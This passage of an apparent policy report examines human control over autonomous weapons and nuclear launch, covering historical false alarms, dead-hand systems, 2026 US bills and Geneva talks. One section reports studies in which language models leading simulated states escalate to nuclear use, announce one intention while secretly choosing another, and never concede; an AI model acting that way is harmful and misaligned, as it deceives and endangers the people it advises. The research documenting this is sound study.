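China's decision-support AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. When the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China responded with a full missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew with casualties. The American players said they would next have considered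 attacking China's aircraft carriers.

RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation, and judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals meant to calm a crisis. It considered escalation least likely when people make the decisions and the losses are machines rather than people, which was roughly how the allies fought. But fighting this way left the allies reacting to China, which chose when to escalate.

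The game therefore gives some support to both views of the pause. It also shows the limits of human approval, because the allied players themselves decided to sink the submarine. This was a single game with imagined weapons, so it can suggest how a crisis might escalate but not how likely escalation is.

### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, reported a massive Soviet missile launch after simulated attack data, of the kind used for training, entered the live system. The computers automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed, according to a memo to President Carter published by the National Security Archive. According to IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), bomber and missile forces went on full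 alert and the emergency airborne command post took off. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no attack, and recognised the false alarm after about six minutes.

IPS also repeats a well-known story in which William Odom supposedly woke his boss Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with a 3 a.m. phone call to report 2,200 incoming missiles. The correction came a minute before Brzezinski planned to recommend retaliation. Odom's notes have since raised doubts about this call, and Brzezinski may have confused two alarms. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a false alarm that left Odom wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes" before a missile hit.

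On 3 June 1980, screens at American command posts showed 2 incoming missiles, then none, then 200, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified records. A computer chip had failed in the equipment that sent NORAD's data to other headquarters. Routine messages reported zero missiles, and the chip had changed some zeros to twos. Bomber crews started their engines, but NORAD's own sensors showed no attack, and officers called off the alert within minutes.

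Three days later, the computers produced almost the same warning. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some crews started their engines again, but this time officers dealt with the alarm without convening a formal threat conference.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more, and its computer gave the warning the highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to advise his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Ground radar showed nothing, although it was too early for radar to detect missiles from America. Petrov later recalled that 23 minutes passed before he was sure. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight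 on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so nobody knows how close the alarm came to causing a war. But he judged whether the warning made sense before passing it on, which the computers of 1979 were not designed to do. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* argues that newer warning systems are faster and harder to understand, and leave less time for such a judgment. Software could apply Petrov's test too, for example by flagging any attack with fewer than 50 missiles as doubtful, but an enemy who learned of that rule could launch 49 so that a real attack would be flagged as doubtful.

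### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

The United States guards against false alarms with a rule called dual phenomenology. Officers treat a warning of attack as confirmed only after two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects have both detected it. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, usually within about a minute of launch. Ground radars detect radio waves reflected off the missile once it has risen above their horizon. Sunlight on clouds may trigger a false satellite warning, but it won't produce a radar echo.

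Suppose each kind of sensor gives one ten-minute false alarm a year, at random. The two alarms would then overlap about once in 26,000 years:

2 × 1 × 1 × (10 ÷ 525,600) ≈ 0.000038 a year

Here 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year, and the 2 is there because either alarm may start first.

A common-cause error can defeat dual confirmation. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the sensors worked, but errors arose in the computers that handled their data. If a shared computer produced a convincing false warning of attack once in 50 years, it would cause almost every double alarm. Dual confirmation helps with such faults only if officers can contact the sensor stations directly, as they did in 1979.

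Two sensors can also detect the same real missile when it threatens nobody. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that Soviet forces had launched two missiles from the Kuril Islands, and that the possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officials held an emergency call and ended it five minutes later, after working out that both missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

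Waiting for a second sensor to confirm an attack leaves less time to respond. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and radar may not detect it for the first 10 minutes or so. Officers must then assess the attack, brief the president and send any order, which could leave the president less than 10 minutes to decide. A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast could arrive in 10 or 15 minutes. An enemy might also destroy the radars first, and commanders would then have to decide whether a warning from a single kind of sensor was enough.

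### When the order to retaliate may never arrive

Governments have also feared being unable to respond to a real attack because it has killed their leaders or cut their communications. One answer is advance delegation, in which leaders authorise subordinates to launch under stated conditions.

In 1957, President Eisenhower secretly authorized some commanders who might be unable to reach him to use nuclear weapons. Admiral Harry Felt, the Pacific commander in Hawaii, lost contact with Washington for part of every day. Felt gave the same authority to officers one level below him, who regularly lost contact with Hawaii. An ordinary radio fault could therefore leave an officer far from Washington with the power to start a nuclear war.

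Another plan authorised a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing after an attack, even a conventional one, regardless of who had carried it out. In 1968 President Johnson changed this to a limited response against the responsible country. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, accepted that delegation could deter an attack on Washington but found the secrecy odd, since delegation can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. According to Bruce Blair, President Clinton quietly reduced delegation around 1993.

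A Soviet submarine came close to using such authority during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Leys recounts in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* that the B-59 had been out of contact with headquarters for two days and had prior permission to use nuclear torpedoes. American ships dropped practice charges to make it surface, and the crew thought they were under attack. Soviet rules required a second confirmation from the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, before a launch, and he refused to give it.

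The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which entered service in the mid-1980s. It is reported to work in this order:

1. Leaders switch it on during a crisis.
2. Sensors look for light, ground shocks and radiation from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks whether it can still communicate with the military leadership.
4. If it finds explosions and no contact, launch authority passes to duty officers in a deep bunker.
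5. If those officers decide to retaliate, they launch command rockets, which fly over the country and radio launch orders to the nuclear missiles.

In this account, people make the decisions at the first and last steps. In some other descriptions, Perimeter fires without the bunker crew, and outsiders cannot inspect the system to find out which version is right. If the first account is right, a loss of contact with commanders cannot cause a launch by itself. But the officers in the bunker would know little beyond the sensor readings, and they would have lost contact with anyone who could correct a mistake.

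Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the Perimeter system, argued that it made war less likely because leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths could wait when they received an uncertain warning. The scholar James Johnson argues, by contrast, that replacing human judgment and empathy with AI in such decisions would be fundamentally destabilising. His objection applies more strongly to a fully automatic system than to one with a bunker crew.

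RAND (2020) describes Russia's Status-6, an underwater nuclear drone, crossing the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour, presumably after an American first strike had destroyed the Kremlin. At that speed, a 7,000-kilometre journey would take almost three days. If someone discovered in that time that the launch was a mistake, they might be unable to recall the drone because radio works badly underwater.

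### Language models in simulated crises

Commanders may also turn to AI for advice in a crisis. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions but wants the US military to use language models to study how crises escalate. Several groups have tested what such models choose when given the role of leader rather than adviser.

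The early tests used models that are now obsolete. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five of them play eight countries over a simulated 14 days, choosing from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that each game began with either a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, according to Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive.

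In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with each model leading a nuclear-armed state. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on the battlefield, appeared in 95% of games, and threats of a strategic nuclear strike in 76%. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

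Payne also simulated accidents, which sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one. The opponent could not tell that the change was accidental. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had escalated a less extreme action it had chosen. In a real force, a second confirmation between the decision and the launch might catch some such errors.

The rules probably encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 won 75% of its games with a deadline and none without one, and it escalated much further when time was short. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

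In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) found more direct evidence that goals matter. In their first two versions of a border crisis, AI players set their own aims and avoided war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so the study could not show which difference from Payne's games mattered.

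*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested a narrower case, in which nine models advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. The instructions told the models that their leaders expected to win. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. Five other models recommended a launch in at least 68% of runs in every scenario and language.

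*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead tested eight models on single decisions, with no game to win. Across 76 escalation scenarios, each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of responses and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. On 24% of the escalation prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some of its five runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A staff officer who asked a model only once would not see this inconsistency. Asking several times would reveal it, but not a bias that affected every answer.

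Newer models were also sensitive to the wording of their instructions. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland with eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. All eight escalated more when the instructions emphasised coercion, while emphasising law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation.

These experiments can show that an adviser is inconsistent, or that a deadline or a change of language alters its advice, but not how often a real crisis would end in nuclear war. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that games played only by models produce data about models, not about human leaders. They suspect that the models learned from a literature with much more about threats than about how to accept defeat. The games also left out most of a real command system, including the officers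 who question a warning and those who carry out the order. Because no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, researchers have no record to check the results against.

### Weighing the two errors

A commander who receives a warning can make two mistakes: acting on a false alarm, or responding too late to a real attack. Waiting to check the warning reduces the first risk but increases the second. In a simple model, waiting is better if:

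(1 − p) × d × F > p × L

Here p is the chance that the attack is real, d is the chance that the wait exposes a false alarm, F is the harm from acting on a false alarm, and L is the extra loss from delay if the attack is real. The table assumes d is 90%.

| Chance that the attack is real | Waiting is better if L is less than |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 900 times F |
| 10% | 8.1 times F |
| 50% | 0.9 times F |
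| 90% | 0.1 times F |

In peacetime, almost all nuclear warnings are false. If a real attack came once in 1,000 years and a serious false alarm once a year, the chance that any one warning was real would be about 0.1%. An immediate launch would be justified only if delaying the response to a real attack did about 900 times as much harm as starting a nuclear war by mistake. The case for waiting is weaker in a crisis, when a real attack is more likely.

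For a ship's missile defence, firing on a false alarm may waste one interceptor (F), while a real attack may destroy the ship and its crew (L), so automatic fire may be reasonable even if most alarms are false. If the target could instead be an airliner with as many people aboard as the ship, F and L are about equal. Waiting is then better unless the chance of a real attack is above about 47%.

The value of d may be close to zero if officers spend the pause looking at the same screen again. Petrov, who used his own judgment, and the officers who called sensor stations directly in 1979 checked their warnings against something other than the computer that had issued them.

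This model covers one decision, but an enemy that expects a state to wait can plan around the delay, for example by trying to destroy the state's missiles and headquarters during the pause. Submarines hidden at sea make that plan much less attractive because they can retaliate hours or days later. A state with only a few missiles, all at known sites, risks more by waiting, so it has a stronger incentive to launch on a warning that may be false. Hiding or dispersing those missiles would give its leaders more time to check the warning.

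## What laws and military rules require

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the rules on them come mostly from the general law of armed conflict and from armed forces' own policies. In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed several laws, and governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting an international instrument.

Four questions help compare these rules. Must a person be able to stop the weapon? What must the weapon do when communications fail? Who must approve a wider set of targets? Must a second person or source confirm the decision to use lethal force?

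Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States has not joined the treaty, though its law of war manual discusses the same precaution. An operator who sees a child climbing down from a targeted truck must reassess the attack and stop it if the expected harm is now excessive. But the treaty doesn't require every weapon to be able to receive a stop command, so in practice the duty to cancel applies only where designers have made cancelling possible. Armies have long fired shells that nobody can recall, and few lawyers think this makes shells unlawful.

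### The Pentagon's directive

The main American policy, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 (last revised in January 2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

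The directive requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch a weapon's functions on and off. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Neither rule requires an operator to be able to call back every weapon in flight.

Under its rule on lost communications, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that loses its link may engage only targets that an authorised person has already selected. If the operator in the truck example had approved an attack on the commander alone, the drone could finish that attack after losing the link but could not add the other three people as targets. The rule does not cover weapons that the Pentagon has approved as autonomous, because they are designed to choose targets without a person.

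Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. A weapon needs a new review if its software or intended targets change substantially. The officials approve a type of weapon and do not decide on particular strikes. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review for urgent military need. The Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on these waivers among the notable AI measures in the defence act for fiscal 2026.

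On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. In July Tan argued for updating the directive's definitions without replacing them. Because the directive is an internal policy, the Pentagon can loosen it without a vote in Congress. Liang connects the Senate bills of 2026 to growing unease about how the administration was revising its AI policies.

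### Three Senate bills

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the bill would turn the 2023 policy into law. Its central term, "ultimate human responsibility", includes the ability of a commander or operator to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" a weapon's use of force. Because of the word "or", a commander who could watch an attack but not stop it might satisfy that part of the definition. A separate list of design requirements is clearer, since it includes both supervision and a means for people to intervene in the use of force or end it.

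The same list requires "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control" when an enemy jams or deceives the weapon. This is an odd remedy for jamming, which cuts the link that manual control needs. A backup radio or fibre-optic cable might preserve control, but the bill does not specify what the weapon must do if the backup also fails.

Kelly's bill is stronger on testing. Before the Pentagon could field any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision, its director of testing would have to certify the weapon. A separate team would first attack the weapon with jamming and false signals, and the weapon would need retesting after any significant software update. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of malfunctions and near misses, including cases where a weapon chose the wrong target but nobody fired. These reports could reveal some of the mistakes that armed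 forces would otherwise never learn about.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, followed on 8 June with the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, which has the most definite rule on lost communications. Any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would have to be unable to select and engage new targets after losing its communications link. This would extend the directive's rule to autonomous weapons, where the risk is greater.

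The ban covers individual targets, specific groups and "general classes or specific types of targets" that an operator has not already selected, but the wording does not settle whether selecting a class counts as selecting every target in it. Suppose an operator selects all tanks of one model before the drone loses contact. On a strict reading, the drone still could not attack a tank that nobody had picked out individually. On a looser reading, it could attack any tank of that model it finds, because the operator has selected the whole class. The looser reading would permit much of what long-range drones now do in Ukraine, which the strict reading would forbid.

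The HALO Act also requires "independent review and analysis" by a designated commander before a weapon attacks previously unauthorised targets or materially expands its target set or area. The bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Read literally, this could mean a general thousands of miles away with a long queue of requests. The rule would be easier to follow if the bill let that officer name a deputy close to the fighting. The clause also requires review of actions that break the law, which suggests a commander could approve them, although another section bans unlawful uses of AI.

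Two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* the same day. The bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with continuous human oversight. Operators would keep the ability "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behaved in unintended or illegal ways. Most of that wording comes from ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020.

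The Coons-Reed bill tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" by creating two levels. A weapon belongs to Level 1 if a failure would pose little or no risk to human life, and to Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. These levels classify risk without specifying how much judgment anyone must exercise, and weapons at both levels go through the same review.

The table compares the directive with the three bills.

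| Rule | Can a person stop the weapon? | What happens when communications fail? | Who approves wider targets? | Is a second confirmation of each strike required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Operators need procedures to deactivate its functions | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms may not choose new targets | Senior officials, if the weapon's intended targets change substantially | No |
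| Kelly's bill | Yes, with two qualifiers | Manual control, with the same qualifiers | No specific rule | No |
| HALO Act | Operators need procedures to terminate and disable all functions | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms may not choose new targets | The designated commander | No, though the commander's review may act as one when targets widen |
| Coons-Reed bill | Yes, if the weapon behaves in unintended or illegal ways | Tests against interference, but no stated default | An operator, if an attack would exceed its planned limits | No |

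A separate bill in the House of Representatives comes closer to dual confirmation. For five years, it would require a source that does not use AI to verify targets generated by AI. An analyst's old file would satisfy this requirement, so the bill might not prevent a strike based on outdated intelligence.

Having a person verify each target might take less labor than critics of such checks expect, at least for planned strikes. If AI proposed 1,000 targets a day and a person spent ten minutes verifying each one, the work would take about 167 hours, or roughly 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts. That is a small number for a force that can strike 1,000 targets a day. Verification would take far more resources if it meant sending an aircraft or a soldier to look.

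### What the qualifiers permit

All the design requirements in Kelly's bill apply "to the maximum extent practicable", which limits how far the Pentagon must go to meet them. The requirements for supervision, intervention and fail-safe manual control also apply only "when appropriate given system design", which could let the Pentagon leave those features out.

The drone that hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 apparently had no antenna. Under Kelly's bill, the manufacturer of a one-way attack drone that searches for targets for an hour without a radio receiver could argue that a stop command is not appropriate for the design because the drone cannot receive one. The decision to omit the receiver would then be the reason for the exemption. Certification might not close this gap, because the testing director has to apply a definition of ultimate human responsibility that contains the same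 phrase about system design.

The qualifiers have a sensible military purpose. Without them, the law might forbid torpedoes and many guided missiles that nobody can recall after launch. A receiver for recall commands adds cost and gives an enemy a signal to jam or forge. A submarine that transmits commands to a weapon may also reveal its position. Congress would have trouble listing exceptions for every existing weapon, let alone future ones.

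A narrower exception could depend on how long the weapon operates after the last human decision. Stopping the missile in the earlier example took 17 seconds, so a stop command would be useless for a missile that flies for only ten. A drone that searches for an hour leaves plenty of time to stop it, so its maker should need a better reason to leave out the receiver. The Pentagon could make exceptions in writing and report them to Congress, which would at least show how often it made them.

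The bans in the Coons-Reed bill have a similar weakness. One forbids lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) described the corresponding measure in the Senate's defence bill as essentially a ban on such uses. But if the Pentagon decides what level is appropriate, the ban adds no limit beyond the Pentagon's own judgment.

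The bill also has an exception for weapons that no person continuously monitors. The defence secretary could use one after finding it "safer and more reliable" than verified alternatives with continuous supervision, and after giving Congress 30 days' notice. A single defence committee could block the exception by objecting. The reasoning is defensible, because if unsupervised software killed fewer civilians, requiring supervision would lead to more civilian deaths. But a weapon that is safer on a test range may be more dangerous in a city, and the exception does not require the secretary to publish the comparison.

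### Exemptions for missile defence

The directive and all three bills treat defensive weapons more leniently because crews have little time to react, but they differ in how much they exempt.

The directive exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review if they target objects rather than people and defend against time-critical or mass attacks. These weapons must still meet the directive's general rules. Because the directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets operators intervene and end engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable, a weapon that nobody could stop would not qualify for the exemption.

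The Coons-Reed bill goes further, exempting similar defences from its policy on human oversight, its requirement for a means of deactivation and its review process. The bill also omits the directive's condition that the weapon must be defending a base, ship or other platform with people on it, so the exemption could cover a future system that defended a whole country as easily as a last-ditch gun on one ship. The bill's separate ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply to these systems.

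Kelly's bill states that it does not prohibit autonomous weapons that intercept "incoming threats", as long as human supervision is part of the operational design. The bill does not limit these threats to missiles or to objects without people aboard. The Vincennes crew who shot down Iran Air 655 and the operator who shot down Flight PS752 both thought the passenger planes were incoming threats.

The HALO Act has the most careful version of the three. It exempts supervised missile defences only from advance review, and only if their engagement zone does not include densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. If the zone does include them, officials would have to certify that the weapon can distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects in crowded surroundings. This would be valuable for a launcher near an airport, but it may not cover a ship in the Strait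 of Hormuz, where airliners cross open water. The Navy may also buy a weapon for the open ocean and later operate it beneath a busy air route. Civilian air traffic would be a better trigger for certification than population on the ground.

An extra review before fielding would not slow down any shot, though defenders of broad exemptions would answer that it could delay a system that sailors need immediately. They can also point out that a missile defence is rarely in a position to kill civilians, whereas missiles regularly threaten ships. Short reaction times justify automatic fire during an attack, but the system should still be tested beforehand. The Patriot accidents of 2003 suggest that such tests should include many friendly aircraft as well as incoming missiles.

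### From the Senate committee to the negotiated defence bill

The bills had their best chance of becoming law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defence policy law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. According to Liang, the draft mostly followed the Coons-Reed bill and took substantial parts of Kelly's. The Republican majority accepted the language into the base text, so it had support from both parties.

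The committee's version would require "ultimate human responsibility" as well as "appropriate levels of human judgment". Weapons would have to allow supervision and intervention, include fail-safe manual control and keep records of how they selected targets. Liang does not report any equivalent of the HALO Act's ban on new targets after lost communications. The committee also gave more work to the Pentagon's testing office, although that year's budget request proposed cutting its funding by two-thirds. The office's certification would offer little protection if it did not have enough engineers.

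*Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate committee's draft, devotes one section to policy on autonomous weapons and another to human oversight of the use of force. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but it leaves more of the details to the department. One argument for the House approach is that the Pentagon can revise a directive quickly as technology changes, though it could also remove a safeguard just as quickly.

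Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, saw both versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Senate version then stalled on 14 July, when a vote to begin considering it failed by 50 to 46; it needed 60 votes (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, urged Congress to put robust safeguards in the final act.

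On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on its own bill and the House-passed bill. At that point the text still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. The committee's announcement does not mention the rules on autonomous weapons, so it does not show whether negotiators kept them. The House's copy, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and on standards for autonomous defences against small drones. Negotiators often weaken or drop measures that only one version contains, so the committee's vote in June is weak evidence about the final law.

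### Limits set by a supplier

A company that sells AI to an armed force can also restrict how the AI is used. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the models' use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company, including designating it a supply-chain risk.

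In August a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

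The government's position has a practical basis. A supplier that could change or withdraw a model during a war would hold an override that no commander controlled. Elected officials are also more accountable to the public for military policy than a company is. But a developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and companies can normally refuse to sell a product for a use they consider unsafe. "Any lawful use" is also a very broad permission when no law forbids fully autonomous weapons.

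Even if the courts let a supplier limit how the Pentagon uses its product, the limit is a weak safeguard. The Pentagon can buy from a competitor, and the company can change its policy. A ban on one kind of use also leaves most details unsettled, such as what a weapon should do when approval arrives late.

### Nuclear launch

Governments have found it easier to agree on human control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Biden-Xi statement is political, has no means of verification and does not bind Russia, which inherited the Soviet Perimeter system.

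The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not define those actions or set a penalty. The Senate committee's 2026 draft would prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to Liang, members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023.

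A ban on AI making the decision to launch nuclear weapons would still allow AI to influence it. If a language model recommended a launch and the president, with six minutes left, agreed, the ban would not apply because a human would have made the decision. Software could also choose the targets or assess whether a warning was genuine. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, but the committee did not adopt it.

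The HALO Act would cover more of the process by forbidding the use of AI to remove a human from "actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. This would probably rule out a system that detected an attack and alerted the president without an officer checking the warning, but it would not guarantee that the officer had independent evidence. None of the proposed bans would require a second person to consent to the president's order.

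One objection to a strict ban on letting AI order a launch is that a state might someday want an automatic response in case an attack killed its leaders. Another is that the ban would be symbolic, because the United States does not plan to give AI that power. A symbolic ban could still be useful if it made later governments debate openly before changing that policy, and it would not take away anything the armed forces now rely on.

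### The Geneva talks

International talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members usually decide by consensus, so one government can block a result. An expert group has spent years preparing a draft text, which relies on "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

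The expert group has concentrated on limits that people set before an attack. Its 2023 report recommended that, where necessary, states restrict the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. These limits are most relevant to the approval of wider target sets. They also still work if jamming cuts the link, provided they are stored on the weapon. But a limit on area and time would not by itself determine what a drone should do about three strangers at a truck. The group has given little attention to requiring a second confirmation for each strike.

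On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. They gave experts two years to draft the text but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The Science Diplomat, a newsletter, reported that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement and that Russia had also resisted binding rules.

Both governments argue that existing law is adequate if states apply it properly. The United States argues partly that autonomous weapons could become more accurate than soldiers, in which case an early ban might lead to more civilian deaths. A nonbinding agreement can also attract states that would refuse a treaty. Critics reply that existing law doesn't specify what a weapon should do by default when it loses contact with its operator, and doesn't clearly require a stop command. They add that states can ignore a nonbinding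 promise if it becomes inconvenient during a war.

China has supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. Among other features, such a weapon cannot be terminated once it has started and operates without human intervention at any stage of the mission. A manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding an off switch, even one that rarely worked in combat. The definition would exclude almost every weapon that exists today, including those China is developing, so China would give up little by supporting the ban.

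European states disagree about how to regulate autonomous weapons. France, Germany and several others have favoured a two-tier approach, which would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulate the rest. Austria has been a leading advocate of a binding treaty. Britain has argued that existing law is sufficient. States on Russia's border have another reason to be cautious about new restrictions, because they may need autonomous weapons to resist a much larger army.

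The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed stricter rules in 2021. The rules would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, they would limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them. They would also require human supervisors who can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. Under these rules, a drone could never choose the four people at the truck by itself, but it could still request permission to attack them, because it would then not be an autonomous weapon.

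Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, also wants a ban on machines that target people and a treaty that requires meaningful human control. Many campaigners would move the negotiations to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia was one of the three states that voted against it. The resolution supported more talks, and the states that voted for it do not necessarily support a ban.

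A treaty made this way might not include the states with the most advanced weapons. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines is the usual precedent. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, yet the ban led many other countries to destroy their stocks and made the mines much less acceptable. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons could come under the same pressure.
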